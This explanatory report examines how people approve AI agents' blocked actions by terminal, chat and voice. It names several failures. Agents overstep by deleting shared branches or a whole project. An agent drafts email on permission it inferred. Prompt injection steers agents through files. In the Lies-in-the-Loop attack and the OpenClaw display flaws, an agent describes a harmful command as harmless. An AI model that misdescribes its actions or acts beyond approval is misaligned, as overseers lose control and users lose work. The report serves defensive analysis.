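# Ambiguity and spoofing in voice and chat approval of blocked AI actions

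## How a blocked AI action becomes a question to a person

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, define AI agents as language models combined with other components that call and execute external tools. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, picks the next step, and ordinary software carries it out by running a command, editing a file, sending a message or paying a bill.

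An AI agent may run a wrong command before anyone notices, so makers of agents usually put a gate between the model's choice and its execution. At the gate, a rule, a classifier or a default setting stops some actions until someone permits them. A blocked action is one that the agent has proposed and the gate has stopped. An approval request is the message that describes the blocked action and asks a person to allow or deny it. The approver is the person entitled to answer.

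### Why the gate stops an action

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, has an unusually well documented gate. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. It may be overeager, understanding the goal but going further towards it than the user would allow. It may make an honest mistake, such as assuming that a shared resource is a test copy. It may be affected by prompt injection, where it treats text in a file or web page as an instruction from the user. Or it may pursue a goal of its own, which Anthropic had not seen in practice when it wrote the post.

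Most of the cases the company adapts from its own incident log are mundane. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a code project, and copies can exist on both the programmer's machine and a shared server. The agent listed the branches on the server, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a delete command, although the user may have meant only the local copies. In another case, an agent prepared to post a faulty script on an outside code-sharing service to get help with it, which would have exposed the script if the user considered it confidential. Neither agent was hostile, and both actions look like reasonable problem-solving, but the users had not clearly agreed to them.

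The simplest gate requires a person to approve nearly every action. Claude Code worked this way by default for most of its history, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approved 97% of prompts. Anthropic took this as a sign that many users were approving by reflex, citing an experiment in which most of 1,053 paid testers let a planted dangerous command through. In August 2026, it began making auto mode the default. In this mode, most of these decisions are made by a permission classifier, a model that allows or blocks actions in place of a person. Auto mode is now the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan.

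### The route through auto mode

Written rules apply first. A user or an administrator can set a rule to allow, forbid or always ask about a given kind of command, and with some exceptions a matching rule decides the outcome immediately. For example, a rule to ask about every `git push`, the command that sends code to a server, brings up a prompt even in auto mode. Rules that allow almost anything, such as any shell command, don't apply while auto mode is on, because they would let the most damaging commands bypass the classifier.

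If no rule applies, Claude Code allows read-only actions and edits inside the project folder, except edits to a set of protected files. Most other actions go to the classifier. The main exception is a command that would delete something like the user's whole home directory. In a terminal session, such a command brings up a prompt with a two-minute countdown, and Claude Code denies the command if the user doesn't answer in time. According to Anthropic's current documentation, after three unanswered prompts of this kind, Claude Code denies such commands without prompting.

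When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the denial before anyone is asked to approve the action. The denial comes with a reason, often just the name of the rule that matched, and an instruction to look for a safer path instead of working around the block. The agent often finds one, and if it doesn't, it can ask the user for approval in the conversation. The user also gets a notification and can open a list of recent denials to mark one for retry. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in the session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the prompted action.

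The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's file of standing instructions, and the agent's tool calls, which are the commands the agent wants to run. In the requests that Claude Code sends, the classifier does not receive the agent's prose or the tools' output. Anthropic removed the prose so that the agent could not influence the classifier's decision with a claim like "the user implicitly approved it earlier". It removed the outputs because hostile text can enter through them. Suppose a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to some address for validation, and the agent tries to do so. The classifier receives the command but not the file, and it blocks the command because it would send passwords to a stranger.

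The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so if the agent cancels a job by its number, the classifier cannot distinguish a number the agent looked up from one it made up. Anthropic accepts this limitation, but removing the user's messages as well would have gone too far. In its tests, a version that received only tool calls missed fewer dangerous actions but also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

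Because the user's messages reach the system that blocks actions, the user can lift many blocks by approving the action in the next message. Anthropic requires that message to describe the exact action. For example, asking the agent to "force-push this branch" authorises overwriting the history on the server, but asking it to "clean up the repo" does not. Some blocks can't be lifted by any message, such as those under the built-in rule against sending data to outsiders. A user who still wants one of these actions must leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

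OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, also uses a model to review actions. Codex can act freely inside an enclosed area called a sandbox and needs permission only for actions outside it. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewing model receives a compact transcript that typically includes the agent's visible updates and relevant tool outputs, but not its hidden reasoning. The reviewer therefore has more context than Claude Code's classifier, but it also reads the two kinds of text that Anthropic removed. After a denial, the agent looks for a materially safer alternative or stops and asks the user. Three denials in a row, or ten within the last fifty reviews, interrupt its turn.

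With a reviewer in place, very few actions reach a person. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative count from inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which rejected seven. The agent found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. Under manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted someone. A careless "yes" in the three cases that reached the user probably does more harm than a careless "yes" to an average prompt, because a reviewer has already objected and the agent has found no other way.

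Sometimes an agent doesn't ask when the user expects it to. Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026, including the Claude chatbot, which has a "Needs approval" setting. With that setting on, the chatbot created an email draft without asking. When asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from the original request.

### Four ways to ask

An approval channel carries the request to a person and the answer back. The four main channels are a dialog in the terminal, a button in a chat, a typed reply and speech. The terminal dialog is designed for an approver who is at the machine. The others exist largely because approvers walk away, and a Claude Code session that hits a permission prompt waits until someone responds. Anthropic can send a push notification when the agent needs a decision. OpenAI brought approvals to the ChatGPT phone app (*Work with Codex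 from anywhere*, 2026), and GitHub's *About remote control* describes remote approval for its Copilot agent.

A terminal dialog hides the least from the approver. Gradion AI's command-line agent, for example, shows a shell command word for word before running it, with the rest of the session on the same screen. For other kinds of action, it shows a pattern that summarises them. Approving takes little effort, since pressing Enter is enough.

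Chat buttons also take little effort, and they let the approver decide on a phone. Little Bear Apps' *Interactive approval*, a guide to a program that links Claude Code to the messaging app Telegram, describes buttons in the chat for approving or denying an action. Each button belongs to one message, which helps tie a tap to one request. But the code, earlier output and other windows aren't on the phone, so all the approver knows about the action is what fits in the message.

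A typed reply requires slightly more from the approver. Anthropic's *Channels reference* describes how Claude Code can forward a prompt to a chat app with a five-letter request ID that ties the answer to one approval request. The approver types "yes" and the ID, and Claude Code applies the answer only if the ID matches an open request. The terminal dialog also stays open, and Claude Code uses whichever answer comes first. A "yes" without the ID reaches the agent as an ordinary chat message and does not approve the action. Current versions relay text of up to 3,500 characters in full and cut the middle out of anything longer. They also replace line breaks with single spaces, so a twenty-line script arrives as one long line.

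In spoken approval, the user has no text to read. HAPI's *Voice assistant* describes a tool for controlling coding agents by voice. The assistant might announce that Claude wants permission to edit three files, and the user says "yes" or "go ahead". The user does not hear which files or what changes unless the assistant mentions them. A spoken answer also goes through more steps than a tap. One service transcribes it, and a language model interprets the transcript and passes a verdict to the coding agent. The user then hears "Permission approved", but as OpenAI's *Voice agent evaluation* points out, a natural-sounding confirmation does not prove that the right actions were completed.

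A low-friction approval takes a single tap, a single word or one short utterance. Pressing Enter, tapping the Telegram button and saying "go ahead" all qualify. The typed reply falls just outside the definition because it must also include a five-letter request ID.

### Two blocked actions and one answer

Suppose a developer asks an agent to tidy up a code project and find out why last night's tests failed, then goes out for lunch. The agent prepares a command to delete old branches from the shared server, and the gate stops it. The agent then turns to the tests and tries to upload a log file to an outside site for analysis, and the gate stops that too. Both actions are now pending. When the developer's phone buzzes, they answer "yes, the first one".

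If that answer reaches Claude Code as ordinary chat, the classifier receives the developer's four words and the tool calls, but not the message in which the agent described the two actions and listed them in order. Anthropic's rule requires an approval to name the action and whatever makes it dangerous, so the four words should not clear either block. An agent with a less strict check would go ahead on its best guess about what the developer meant.

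Whether such an answer amounts to oversight depends on six conditions. They are a working checklist, not any vendor's standard.

1. The approver paid attention. Someone who has tapped "approve" forty times that morning may not have read the forty-first request.
2. The approver saw the real action. "Delete old branches" could stand for three abandoned experiments or for a colleague's unfinished work, and "a log file" might contain a password.
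3. The approver meant this action. The first one could be the first to be blocked, or the one at the top of the phone's screen.
4. The approver meant no more than this. A "yes" to one deletion is not obviously a "yes" to the next, yet some systems offer to stretch it: in OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session.
5. The system heard the answer correctly. This applies above all to speech, where a street or a bad connection stands between the approver and the verdict.
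6. The person who answered was entitled to decide. Anthropic warns that anyone who can reply through a chat channel can approve or deny actions in the session, so the developer's phone, left on a table, carries the developer's authority.

An approval has to meet all six requirements, and meeting one does little for the others. A request ID would settle which of the two actions the developer meant, but it would not make the developer read the list of branches or stop a stranger holding the phone from copying the five letters.

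## Whether the approver is paying attention

Someone who approves a request without reading it has not overseen the action, even if it turns out to be harmless. This problem is usually called approval fatigue, meaning that people scrutinize requests less as they answer more of them. Anthropic uses the term in much the same way. People stop reading for several reasons, not only the tiredness that the name suggests, and a remedy for one may not work for another.

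### Why people stop reading

Habituation is a weaker response to a repeated stimulus. An approver reacts less to the hundredth identical dialog than to the first, even when rested and unhurried. A dialog that looks different can restore some of the reaction. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a study of habituation in code review, mentions two related effects. In a vigilance decrement, people who monitor something for a long time get worse at it. In the cry-wolf effect, people respond less to an alarm after repeated false alarms. Approval requests encourage all three effects because they look alike, keep coming for hours and are nearly always harmless.

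People also check less when good results have earned their trust, which can be sensible. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. One checked the system's work at first, then handed the work over once it was clearly doing a good job. Another became careful again after an AI cited an article that did not exist. Unlike habituation, this kind of trust responds to evidence. It misleads when past results are a poor guide to the next action. For example, a hundred correct test runs don't show that an agent can tell an abandoned branch from a colleague's unfinished work.

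Pressure to finish doesn't depend on the number of requests, and it can make an approver careless even with the first one of the day. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. One interviewee described having three hours to deliver something and reading none of the generated code. Another often approved requests without much thought because they were rushing to finish, and fewer requests would not have helped either of them much.

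These causes are hard to separate in real data. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from AI agents. A pull request is a set of finished code changes that someone must accept before they join a project. Reviewing one takes more work than answering an approval request, but in both cases a person accepts or rejects an agent's work. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the reviewers' earliest tenth of reviews to 42.4% in their latest tenth, while comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over roughly the same months, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall.

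Visible signs of scrutiny declined, but the cause is uncertain. Yu and colleagues favour habituation, arguing that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would approve more but inspect just as deeply. That is doubtful, because trust is itself a reason to inspect less, and a reviewer who approves a change usually has fewer faults to comment on. The agents may also have improved during the seven months, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality. Workload may have mattered too, because the median time from opening a pull request to reviewing it rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours.

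*Beyond Lexical Metrics* also reports that the approval rate in its data followed a roughly straight line, with no abrupt shift. If scrutiny declines this way, a reviewer may never notice the change.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

Anthropic reported a 97% approval rate for Claude Code, and 93% in an earlier post. These figures don't show whether reviewers were careless, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if few requests were dangerous. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. A perfect reviewer refuses those ten and approves the rest, a rate of 99%. A reviewer who approves everything without looking has a rate of 100%, only one percentage point higher.

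Real reviewers also refuse harmless requests, perhaps because the agent has picked a clumsy method or because they have changed their minds. This makes the approval rate even less informative. Let *d* be the share of requests that are dangerous, *c* the share of dangerous requests that the reviewer refuses, and *f* the share of harmless requests that the reviewer refuses. Then:

approval rate = 1 − *dc* − (1 − *d*)*f*

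If 1% of requests are dangerous (*d* = 1%), a reviewer who catches all of them and refuses 2% of the harmless requests has an approval rate of 97.0%. So does a reviewer who catches none of them and refuses 3% of the harmless requests, which means the approval rate from production is consistent with either reviewer.

The rise in the approval rate from 93% to 97% has the same weakness. Refusals more than halved, which could mean that users had grown careless or that the agent was proposing fewer bad actions.

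Claude sometimes presents a plan for approval before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these plans. This shows that users don't approve everything, and Anthropic takes it as a sign that they scrutinise plans more closely than single commands. But a plan contains many choices that a user might dislike, while most single commands contain none, so a reviewer could give both the same attention and still reject far more plans.

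A long run of approvals is also weak evidence that the approver has stopped paying attention. Yu and colleagues suggest that teams flag such runs for a second inspection. This is reasonable for pull requests, since their reviewers approved fewer than half, so a long run would be unusual. But if 1% of permission prompts are dangerous, a reviewer who refuses exactly those will still approve 50 in a row about 60% of the time.

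Five planted requests reveal more about a reviewer's attention than thousands of ordinary approvals, because the right answer to a planted request is known in advance. Suppose a company slips five plainly dangerous requests into a reviewer's ordinary work, and the reviewer catches or misses each one independently. A careful reviewer who catches 90% of such requests will catch at least four of the five about 92% of the time. A careless reviewer who catches 14% will do so less than 0.2% of the time.

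The planted requests need to be plainly dangerous, because a reviewer who approves a borderline action may have read it carefully and disagreed with whoever planted it. In Turan's *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers labelled 125 agent actions by risk and agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52 (1 is complete agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

### The planted-command experiment

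Anthropic used this method on a large scale in its August 2026 study. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

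The testers caught the command 143 times out of 1,053, or 13.6%. Auto mode's permission classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, and the testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
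| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The classifier caught nearly everything that the testers caught. It blocked 937 commands, and the testers refused only six that it missed, bringing the total stopped to 943. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. The 5% is imprecise because it rests on those six refusals, but it doesn't support the idea that people notice what a classifier overlooks.

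The testers also did worse as sessions went on. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This is the closest thing to a direct measurement of approval fatigue in people working with an agent. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose when the command appeared at random. If people who click quickly were more likely to get past 50 prompts, some of the decline reflects differences between testers rather than fatigue.

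The early figure is more worrying than the decline, because around 83% of testers approved a dangerous command before a long run of prompts could have tired them. Fatigue within the session accounts for at most another 12 percentage points. The testers may have brought habits from earlier work, failed to understand the command, or assumed that nothing in a test could do any damage, and the experiment can't distinguish these explanations. Shorter sessions and regular breaks would help little, since on these numbers they would bring the catch rate back to only about 17%.

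### How far the result carries

The most obvious reason for doubt is that the testers were not working on their own code and had nothing of their own to lose. A survey by Salerno and colleagues suggests that this matters. Of the 107 respondents who answered its permission questions, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment, and 30.8% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. The 13.6% figure may therefore understate how often developers would catch the same commands in a real project. But the testers may also have been more careful than usual because they knew someone was evaluating them.

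Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, because it sells Claude Code and published the study a week before it began making the classifier the default. It doesn't list the planted commands in its article, so outsiders can't check whether they happened to resemble actions the classifier's rules already cover. If they did, that could have inflated the 89%. It is harder to see how the choice of commands could have produced the 13.6%, unless they were less clearly dangerous to a human reader than Anthropic believed.

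The day after the announcement, the software developer Simon Willison accepted that the classifier was better than constantly asking people to confirm actions, but pointed out that it still missed 11% of the planted commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, not of the tester study.

Some evidence from users with real projects at stake is consistent with the experiment. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had already flagged. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and people who approve commands by hand may do riskier work. The sample also covers only flagged sessions, so neither percentage describes ordinary use.

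Approvers did much better in an independent experiment. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited people from outside the software industry. In one arm, 34 participants allowed or denied each of 18 actions that a simulated assistant proposed over a day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. Participants blocked 59.6% of these and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required. They spent only about eight seconds per request on average.

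Yan's participants had nothing real at stake, so an artificial setting can't be the whole explanation for the 13.6%. Other differences between the experiments may matter more:

- Yan's participants answered only 18 requests, and more than a third of those deserved suspicion, so they kept meeting reasons to refuse.
- Each request described the action in plain language, with the recipient or the amount where there was one.
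- Supervising the assistant was the whole job, while Anthropic's testers were trying to get through a coding task.

Not every approval in Yan's study was careless, either. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, which was not part of the task but which many travellers would welcome. No study has varied these conditions one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown. Still, the gap between 14% and 60% suggests that attention depends heavily on the design of the request and the work during which it appears.

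Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. This advice makes sense only if people read more carefully when the stakes are high. Practitioners say that people do, but the tester study could neither confirm nor refute it.

### What practitioners say about their own attention

Respondents to the survey by Salerno and colleagues reported more care than the experiment found. Of these respondents, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. They could choose more than one answer. Many said they look at only part of a request, such as the file it names (31.8%) or the command or title (25.2%). Most (76.6%) said they check more carefully when a request would write, delete or gain extra privileges.

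If people really did this, most of them should catch an obviously destructive command. The survey and the experiment don't strictly contradict each other, because their samples differ and the testers' setting was artificial. But people are also poor judges of their own attention. A third of the survey respondents said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues think this is probably an underestimate.

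In the interviews, practitioners described this decline in their own words. One worried a good deal about permissions at first but eventually "stopped caring" after repeatedly seeing similar requests. Another read each request and found the work exhausting. A third complained of having to click something every ten seconds, which defeated the purpose of a faster tool. This last complaint is about lost time rather than tiredness, and an approver has an incentive not to check a request if checking it takes longer than doing the action by hand.

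Dissanayake and colleagues tested the gap between confidence and attention in a laboratory by giving 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes passed the automatic checks despite a silent defect, and sometimes visibly failed them. Participants readily recognised the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident, in many cases after running generic checks that could not have revealed the problem.

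A dangerous approval request is like a silent defect because it appears in the same dialog as every other request, and nothing fails until after the approver approves it.

A better interface can make approvers more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies of people checking a record of an agent's steps. A redesigned interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped participants find errors faster and made them more confident, but it did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. A company that asks its approvers whether they feel in control will therefore learn little about whether they catch dangerous actions.

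Salerno and colleagues also conclude that if people approve because they are tired or in a hurry, a long record of approvals is weak evidence of what they want. A system that learns preferences from that record would treat inattentive approvals as standing permission.

### When people stop being asked

Some users respond to constant approval requests by turning them off. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing access to files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub, where programmers report software faults, and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a vulnerability database. The reports include confirmed damage, demonstrated attacks and weaknesses that had not yet caused harm.

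Zhong and colleagues judged that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, often called "YOLO mode", so nobody examined the action before it ran. In 31, the agent asked for approval, but the prompt told the user too little about what the command would do, which is a problem even for an attentive approver. A few reports fall into both groups.

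The classification of the 290 reports has no category for an approver who received a clear request and approved it without reading it. Such approvals may still have happened, since people who post about a disaster may not mention or remember clicking "yes". Nobody knows how many sessions ended without trouble, so the reports can illustrate how oversight fails but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

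Some of the harm from approval fatigue occurs when users turn prompts off. Zhong and colleagues explain that users accept the risk of automatic approval because the alternative is to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. One user of the coding tool Cursor disabled its delete protection so that the agent could clear up some duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips all permission prompts. An approval rate excludes these sessions because it counts only the prompts that people receive.

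### What browser warnings showed

Browser makers had to deal with inattentive clicking long before AI agents existed. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt tested the common belief that people ignore security warnings, using data that Mozilla Firefox and Google Chrome reported on more than 25 million warnings shown to users. Users heeded most of the malware and phishing warnings, continuing past a tenth of Firefox's and a quarter of Chrome's.

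The results were very different for SSL warnings, which appear when a browser can't verify that a site's connection is secure. Firefox users continued past 33% of these warnings and Chrome users past 70.2%. In a passage quoted by the security company Bitdefender, Akhawe and Felt took the Chrome figure as a sign that a warning's design can greatly affect users' behaviour.

According to TechCentral.ie's *Study finds Internet users actually heed browser warnings*, Chrome's warning took one click to bypass and Firefox's took three. Firefox also showed a picture of a policeman and described the site as untrusted. Because the clicks, picture and wording all differed, we can't tell from the comparison which of them mattered. The two browsers may also have attracted different kinds of users.

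Continuing past an SSL warning is not always a mistake, because some warnings come from harmless faults in a site's setup. The raw percentages, like an approval rate, therefore don't measure how often people chose wrongly. Comparing the browsers helps a little, since both groups of users visit many of the same sites.

Keeping users attentive is harder with permission prompts than with browser warnings. Most people rarely see a malware warning, and it interrupts them with a message that something is wrong. An agent that asks about every command uses the same dialog for running a routine test and for deleting a server's files, so its users have little chance to learn which dialogs deserve attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* treats attention as a finite pool, so each routine request leaves less of it for a dangerous one.

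### Phones, chat buttons and voice

No published study appears to have measured whether people pay attention when they approve agent actions by phone notification, chat button or voice, for example by planting a dangerous request and counting how many approvers catch it. Research on voice agents has concentrated on latency, turn-taking, retrieval and task completion. *Voice Agents* (2026) lists established measures of these, and notes that doing well on them does not establish that an agent produced the intended result. None of them measures whether the person approving an action was paying attention.

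The closest figure on whether approvers pay attention comes from login approvals. Many companies ask employees to confirm a login on their phone after entering a password. An attacker who has stolen the password can trigger these requests repeatedly, hoping the employee eventually approves one. In *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks*, Weinert (2022) reported from Microsoft's studies that about 1% of users accept a simple request on the first try. These requests arrive as phone notifications, text messages or voice calls. An attacker with the passwords of 500 employees could therefore expect about five of them to approve the first request.

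The gap between this 1% and the 86% of testers who approved a dangerous command doesn't show that people are more careful on their phones, because the two groups faced different tasks. The 1% measures how often people approve a login they never started, when they have no reason to expect a request and should refuse any that arrives. A developer whose agent is working expects requests and should approve nearly all of them, so they have to find the one bad action among many that they did want.

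Approval by phone could be better or worse than approval at a desk, and without measurements either guess is reasonable. Someone in a queue at a café has less context and more distractions. But if a classifier handles the routine cases first, that person gets few requests and may read each one carefully.

Microsoft's remedy for logins doesn't carry over easily to approving an agent's actions. Its app can ask the user to type a two-digit number from the login screen, and it can show the login's location and the application's name. Weinert reported that the two measures together eliminated these attacks in studies of live customer environments. The number works because an employee who didn't start the login can't see the login screen and so doesn't know what to type. A developer approving an agent's action did start the session, so they would have the number and could copy it correctly without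 reading the command.

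## Whether the approver is shown the real action

An attentive approver can still approve the wrong action if the request misdescribes it. In many systems the agent writes the description, so the approver has to judge the action by the agent's own account of it. Weng (2026) points out in *What You Approve Is What Executes* that a compromised agent can describe one action and run another.

Claude Code withholds the agent's prose from its permission classifier, but a person making the decision on a phone may receive mostly that prose.

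The description an approver sees can be wrong by accident or on purpose. An honest summary can leave out the detail that matters, and software can cut off a long command to fit the screen. An agent under an attacker's control can also describe a harmful action as harmless. Better instructions might improve an agent's honest summaries, but they won't help if the agent is following an attacker's instructions instead.

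### When an honest summary leaves too much out

Suppose an agent asks to "delete old branches", and its command would delete every branch whose name starts with "test", including one with a week of a colleague's unfinished work. The description is honest and roughly true, but even a careful approver couldn't tell from it that the colleague would lose that work.

Claude Code's chat relay shows how easily an approver can be shown something other than the real action. According to Anthropic's guide for programmers who connect Claude Code to a chat app, when a permission prompt opens, the relay sends a request ID, the tool's name, a description and a preview of the tool's arguments. For a shell command, Claude writes the description, and Claude Code substitutes the command itself only if Claude gave none.

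The preview is closer to the real action. For a shell command, it contains the command, and for a new file, it contains the file's location and the start of its contents. The May 2026 version of the guide gives a 200-character limit for the preview, or about 35 words of English. A command that names a dozen branches could easily be longer.

The guide also allowed developers to drop the preview if they had room for only one line, and its sample code dropped it. The sample sent the tool's name, Claude's description and instructions for replying. A developer who copied it would get a phone message like "Claude wants to run Bash: Delete old branches" (Bash runs shell commands), with no way to see which branches.

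A sensible request would show the raw command and a plain-language description together, and make clear which part the agent wrote. Many people can't read raw commands, and even programmers find some of them slow to decipher. Yan's participants, who read truthful descriptions in plain language, caught far more of the bad actions than Anthropic's testers did. The plain language can't account for the whole difference, but it probably didn't hurt.

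### When the screen shows less than the computer runs

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and can control through chat apps. It can ask a person for approval before it runs a shell command outside its sandbox. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-53829* (2026), an entry in the US government's public database of software flaws, versions before 2026.5.18 could hide the end of a long command on the approval screen, then run the full command after approval.

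An attacker could put something harmful in the part that the approver couldn't see. The advisory that Corgea's *OpenClaw* reproduces rates the flaw as high severity and calls it an "approval integrity problem". It also says that only someone with authenticated access could create such a request, which limits the danger. An agent compromised by prompt injection might have been able to create one, since agents create these requests in their normal work, but the advisory doesn't discuss that case.

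The flaw could also have led the approver to accept an honest agent's mistake near the end of a long, badly written command, because the text shown would have been just as incomplete.

SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-53829* reports that OpenClaw now refuses any request too long to display, so the approver always sees the full text of what will run. Showing the whole command in a scrolling window would have been a less strict fix, but people may not scroll, and few would read thousands of characters of code on a phone.

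This was OpenClaw's second flaw of this kind in a few months. OSV's *Node-host approvals could show misleading shell payloads instead of the executed argv* (2026) describes the other, from March. Commands often come wrapped inside other commands, and OpenClaw extracted the inner part and displayed only that. An attacker could make the outer part do something else. OpenClaw now ties the approval to the exact command and treats the extracted text as a secondary preview. In both cases, a simplification meant to help the reader allowed the display to differ from the action.

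If a system refuses long commands, an agent with a long but legitimate script may have to save it as a file and ask permission to run the file. The approver then sees a short, complete command, such as `bash setup.sh`, but still doesn't know what the script will do. The file could also change between the approval and the run.

OpenClaw tries to prevent such changes. According to its *Exec approvals* documentation, OpenClaw stores the command when it creates the request and rejects the run if the command or its working folder changes afterwards. It also tries to identify the one local file that the command would execute, and denies the run if that file changes after approval. The documentation calls this file check "best-effort" because some programs load further files in ways that OpenClaw can't follow. OpenClaw explains elsewhere that if it can't identify exactly one file for such a command,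 it refuses to run the command based on an approval. These checks are meant to stop a changed file from running, but the approver still has to open the file to see what it contains.

### When the description is false on purpose

In 2025, the security company Checkmarx disclosed an attack it named Lies-in-the-Loop, in which an attacker gets an agent to give a harmful action a harmless description. According to Weng, the vendors who received the disclosure decided that the attack was not among the threats they commit to defending against.

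Users rely on the approval request most when something has gone wrong with the agent, and an approval that works only when the agent describes its actions accurately offers little protection then. The vendors' position still has some merit, because an attacker who controls the agent can do harm in many ways besides giving a false description.

People don't seem to be good at noticing when their own agent has been compromised. For *Are You Sure?* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues recruited 303 people online. Most used AI models every day or frequently, and 39% worked in IT or other technical jobs. Each participant completed three of nine tasks with the help of an agent that the researchers had secretly compromised. The tasks included choosing a job candidate from CVs, writing a medical report and replying to email. In the travel task, the agent inflated one company's price to push the traveller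 towards another. The mail agent leaked private information in a reply and deleted the evidence.

Afterwards, the researchers asked neutral questions, such as whether participants had noticed anything unusual in the agent's output. "Unsure" counted as noticing. The answers depended on which of three warnings the participant had received:

| Warning | Noticed something |
|---|---|
| A notice shown once at the start | 8.6% |
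| A reminder beside every reply from the agent | 20.0% |
| An alert that interrupted work when the output was suspicious | 25.0% |

Even in the best result, participants reported nothing unusual in three quarters of cases, although the alert appeared at the right moment and they had to acknowledge it before continuing. The evidence that an alert works better than a standing reminder is also weak. The paper gives group sizes of about 100 each in one place and 183, 60 and 60 in its results. With groups of 60, the difference between 20% and 25% could easily be due to chance. Every participant worked with compromised agents, so the study doesn't show how many people would have reported something odd about an uncompromised one. Some participants who saw the alert may have been reporting the alert itself.

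The paper also reports that 2.7% of participants correctly identified the deception. This figure is hard to use because the paper elsewhere gives the same number as the share who noticed anything at all after the one-time notice.

The alert helped most where checking was easy. Noticing rose from 6.3% with the one-time notice to 40% with the alert in the cover-letter task, and from 9.8% to 50% in a web-search task. It rose only from 7.9% to 15% for travel and from 9.3% to 15% for email. Li and colleagues explain that a person can check a letter at a glance, while checking an itinerary means comparing prices and times. If 60 people shared the nine tasks, each alert figure comes from about 20 people, too few for the exact percentages to be reliable. The explanation is still plausible, and it suggests that a warning on an approval request should come with an easy way to check the action, such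 as a list of the branches the command would delete.

People who missed the deception often trusted the agent more afterwards, especially if they had seen warnings such as reminders or alerts. One participant said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". A shield icon or the words "security check" on an approval request could reassure people in the same way without giving them any information about the action.

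Participants in this study were trying to finish a task, and nobody asked them to allow or deny a particular action. People might do better with an explicit approval request. But the request would have to describe the action accurately, and a compromised agent can choose a description that raises no suspicion.

### What repeated login prompts taught

Attackers were deceiving approvers before AI agents became common. A phone prompt that asks an employee to confirm a login is genuine, but in its simplest form it doesn't show who is trying to log in, which is the most important fact.

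In September 2022, an attacker who had an Uber contractor's password used this gap to enter the company's systems. The attacker repeatedly tried to log in, and each attempt sent a prompt to the contractor's phone. The contractor refused at first but eventually accepted one. The attacker reportedly also contacted the contractor while posing as Uber's IT staff and said that accepting would make the prompts stop. If so, the contractor received a real request with a false explanation, much like an approver whose compromised agent describes a harmful command as routine.

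An agent that keeps proposing slight variations on an action the user has refused can wear the user down, even if no one intends it. This is a good reason to limit repeated requests, as Claude Code and Codex do when a reviewer has blocked several actions in a row.

The login industry's main response was number matching, in which the employee copies a number from the login screen into the phone app. This works because it checks whether the employee started the login, which is nearly the same as checking whether the login should go ahead. Knowing where a request came from doesn't settle whether an agent's action should go ahead, because the harmful request comes from the approver's own agent.

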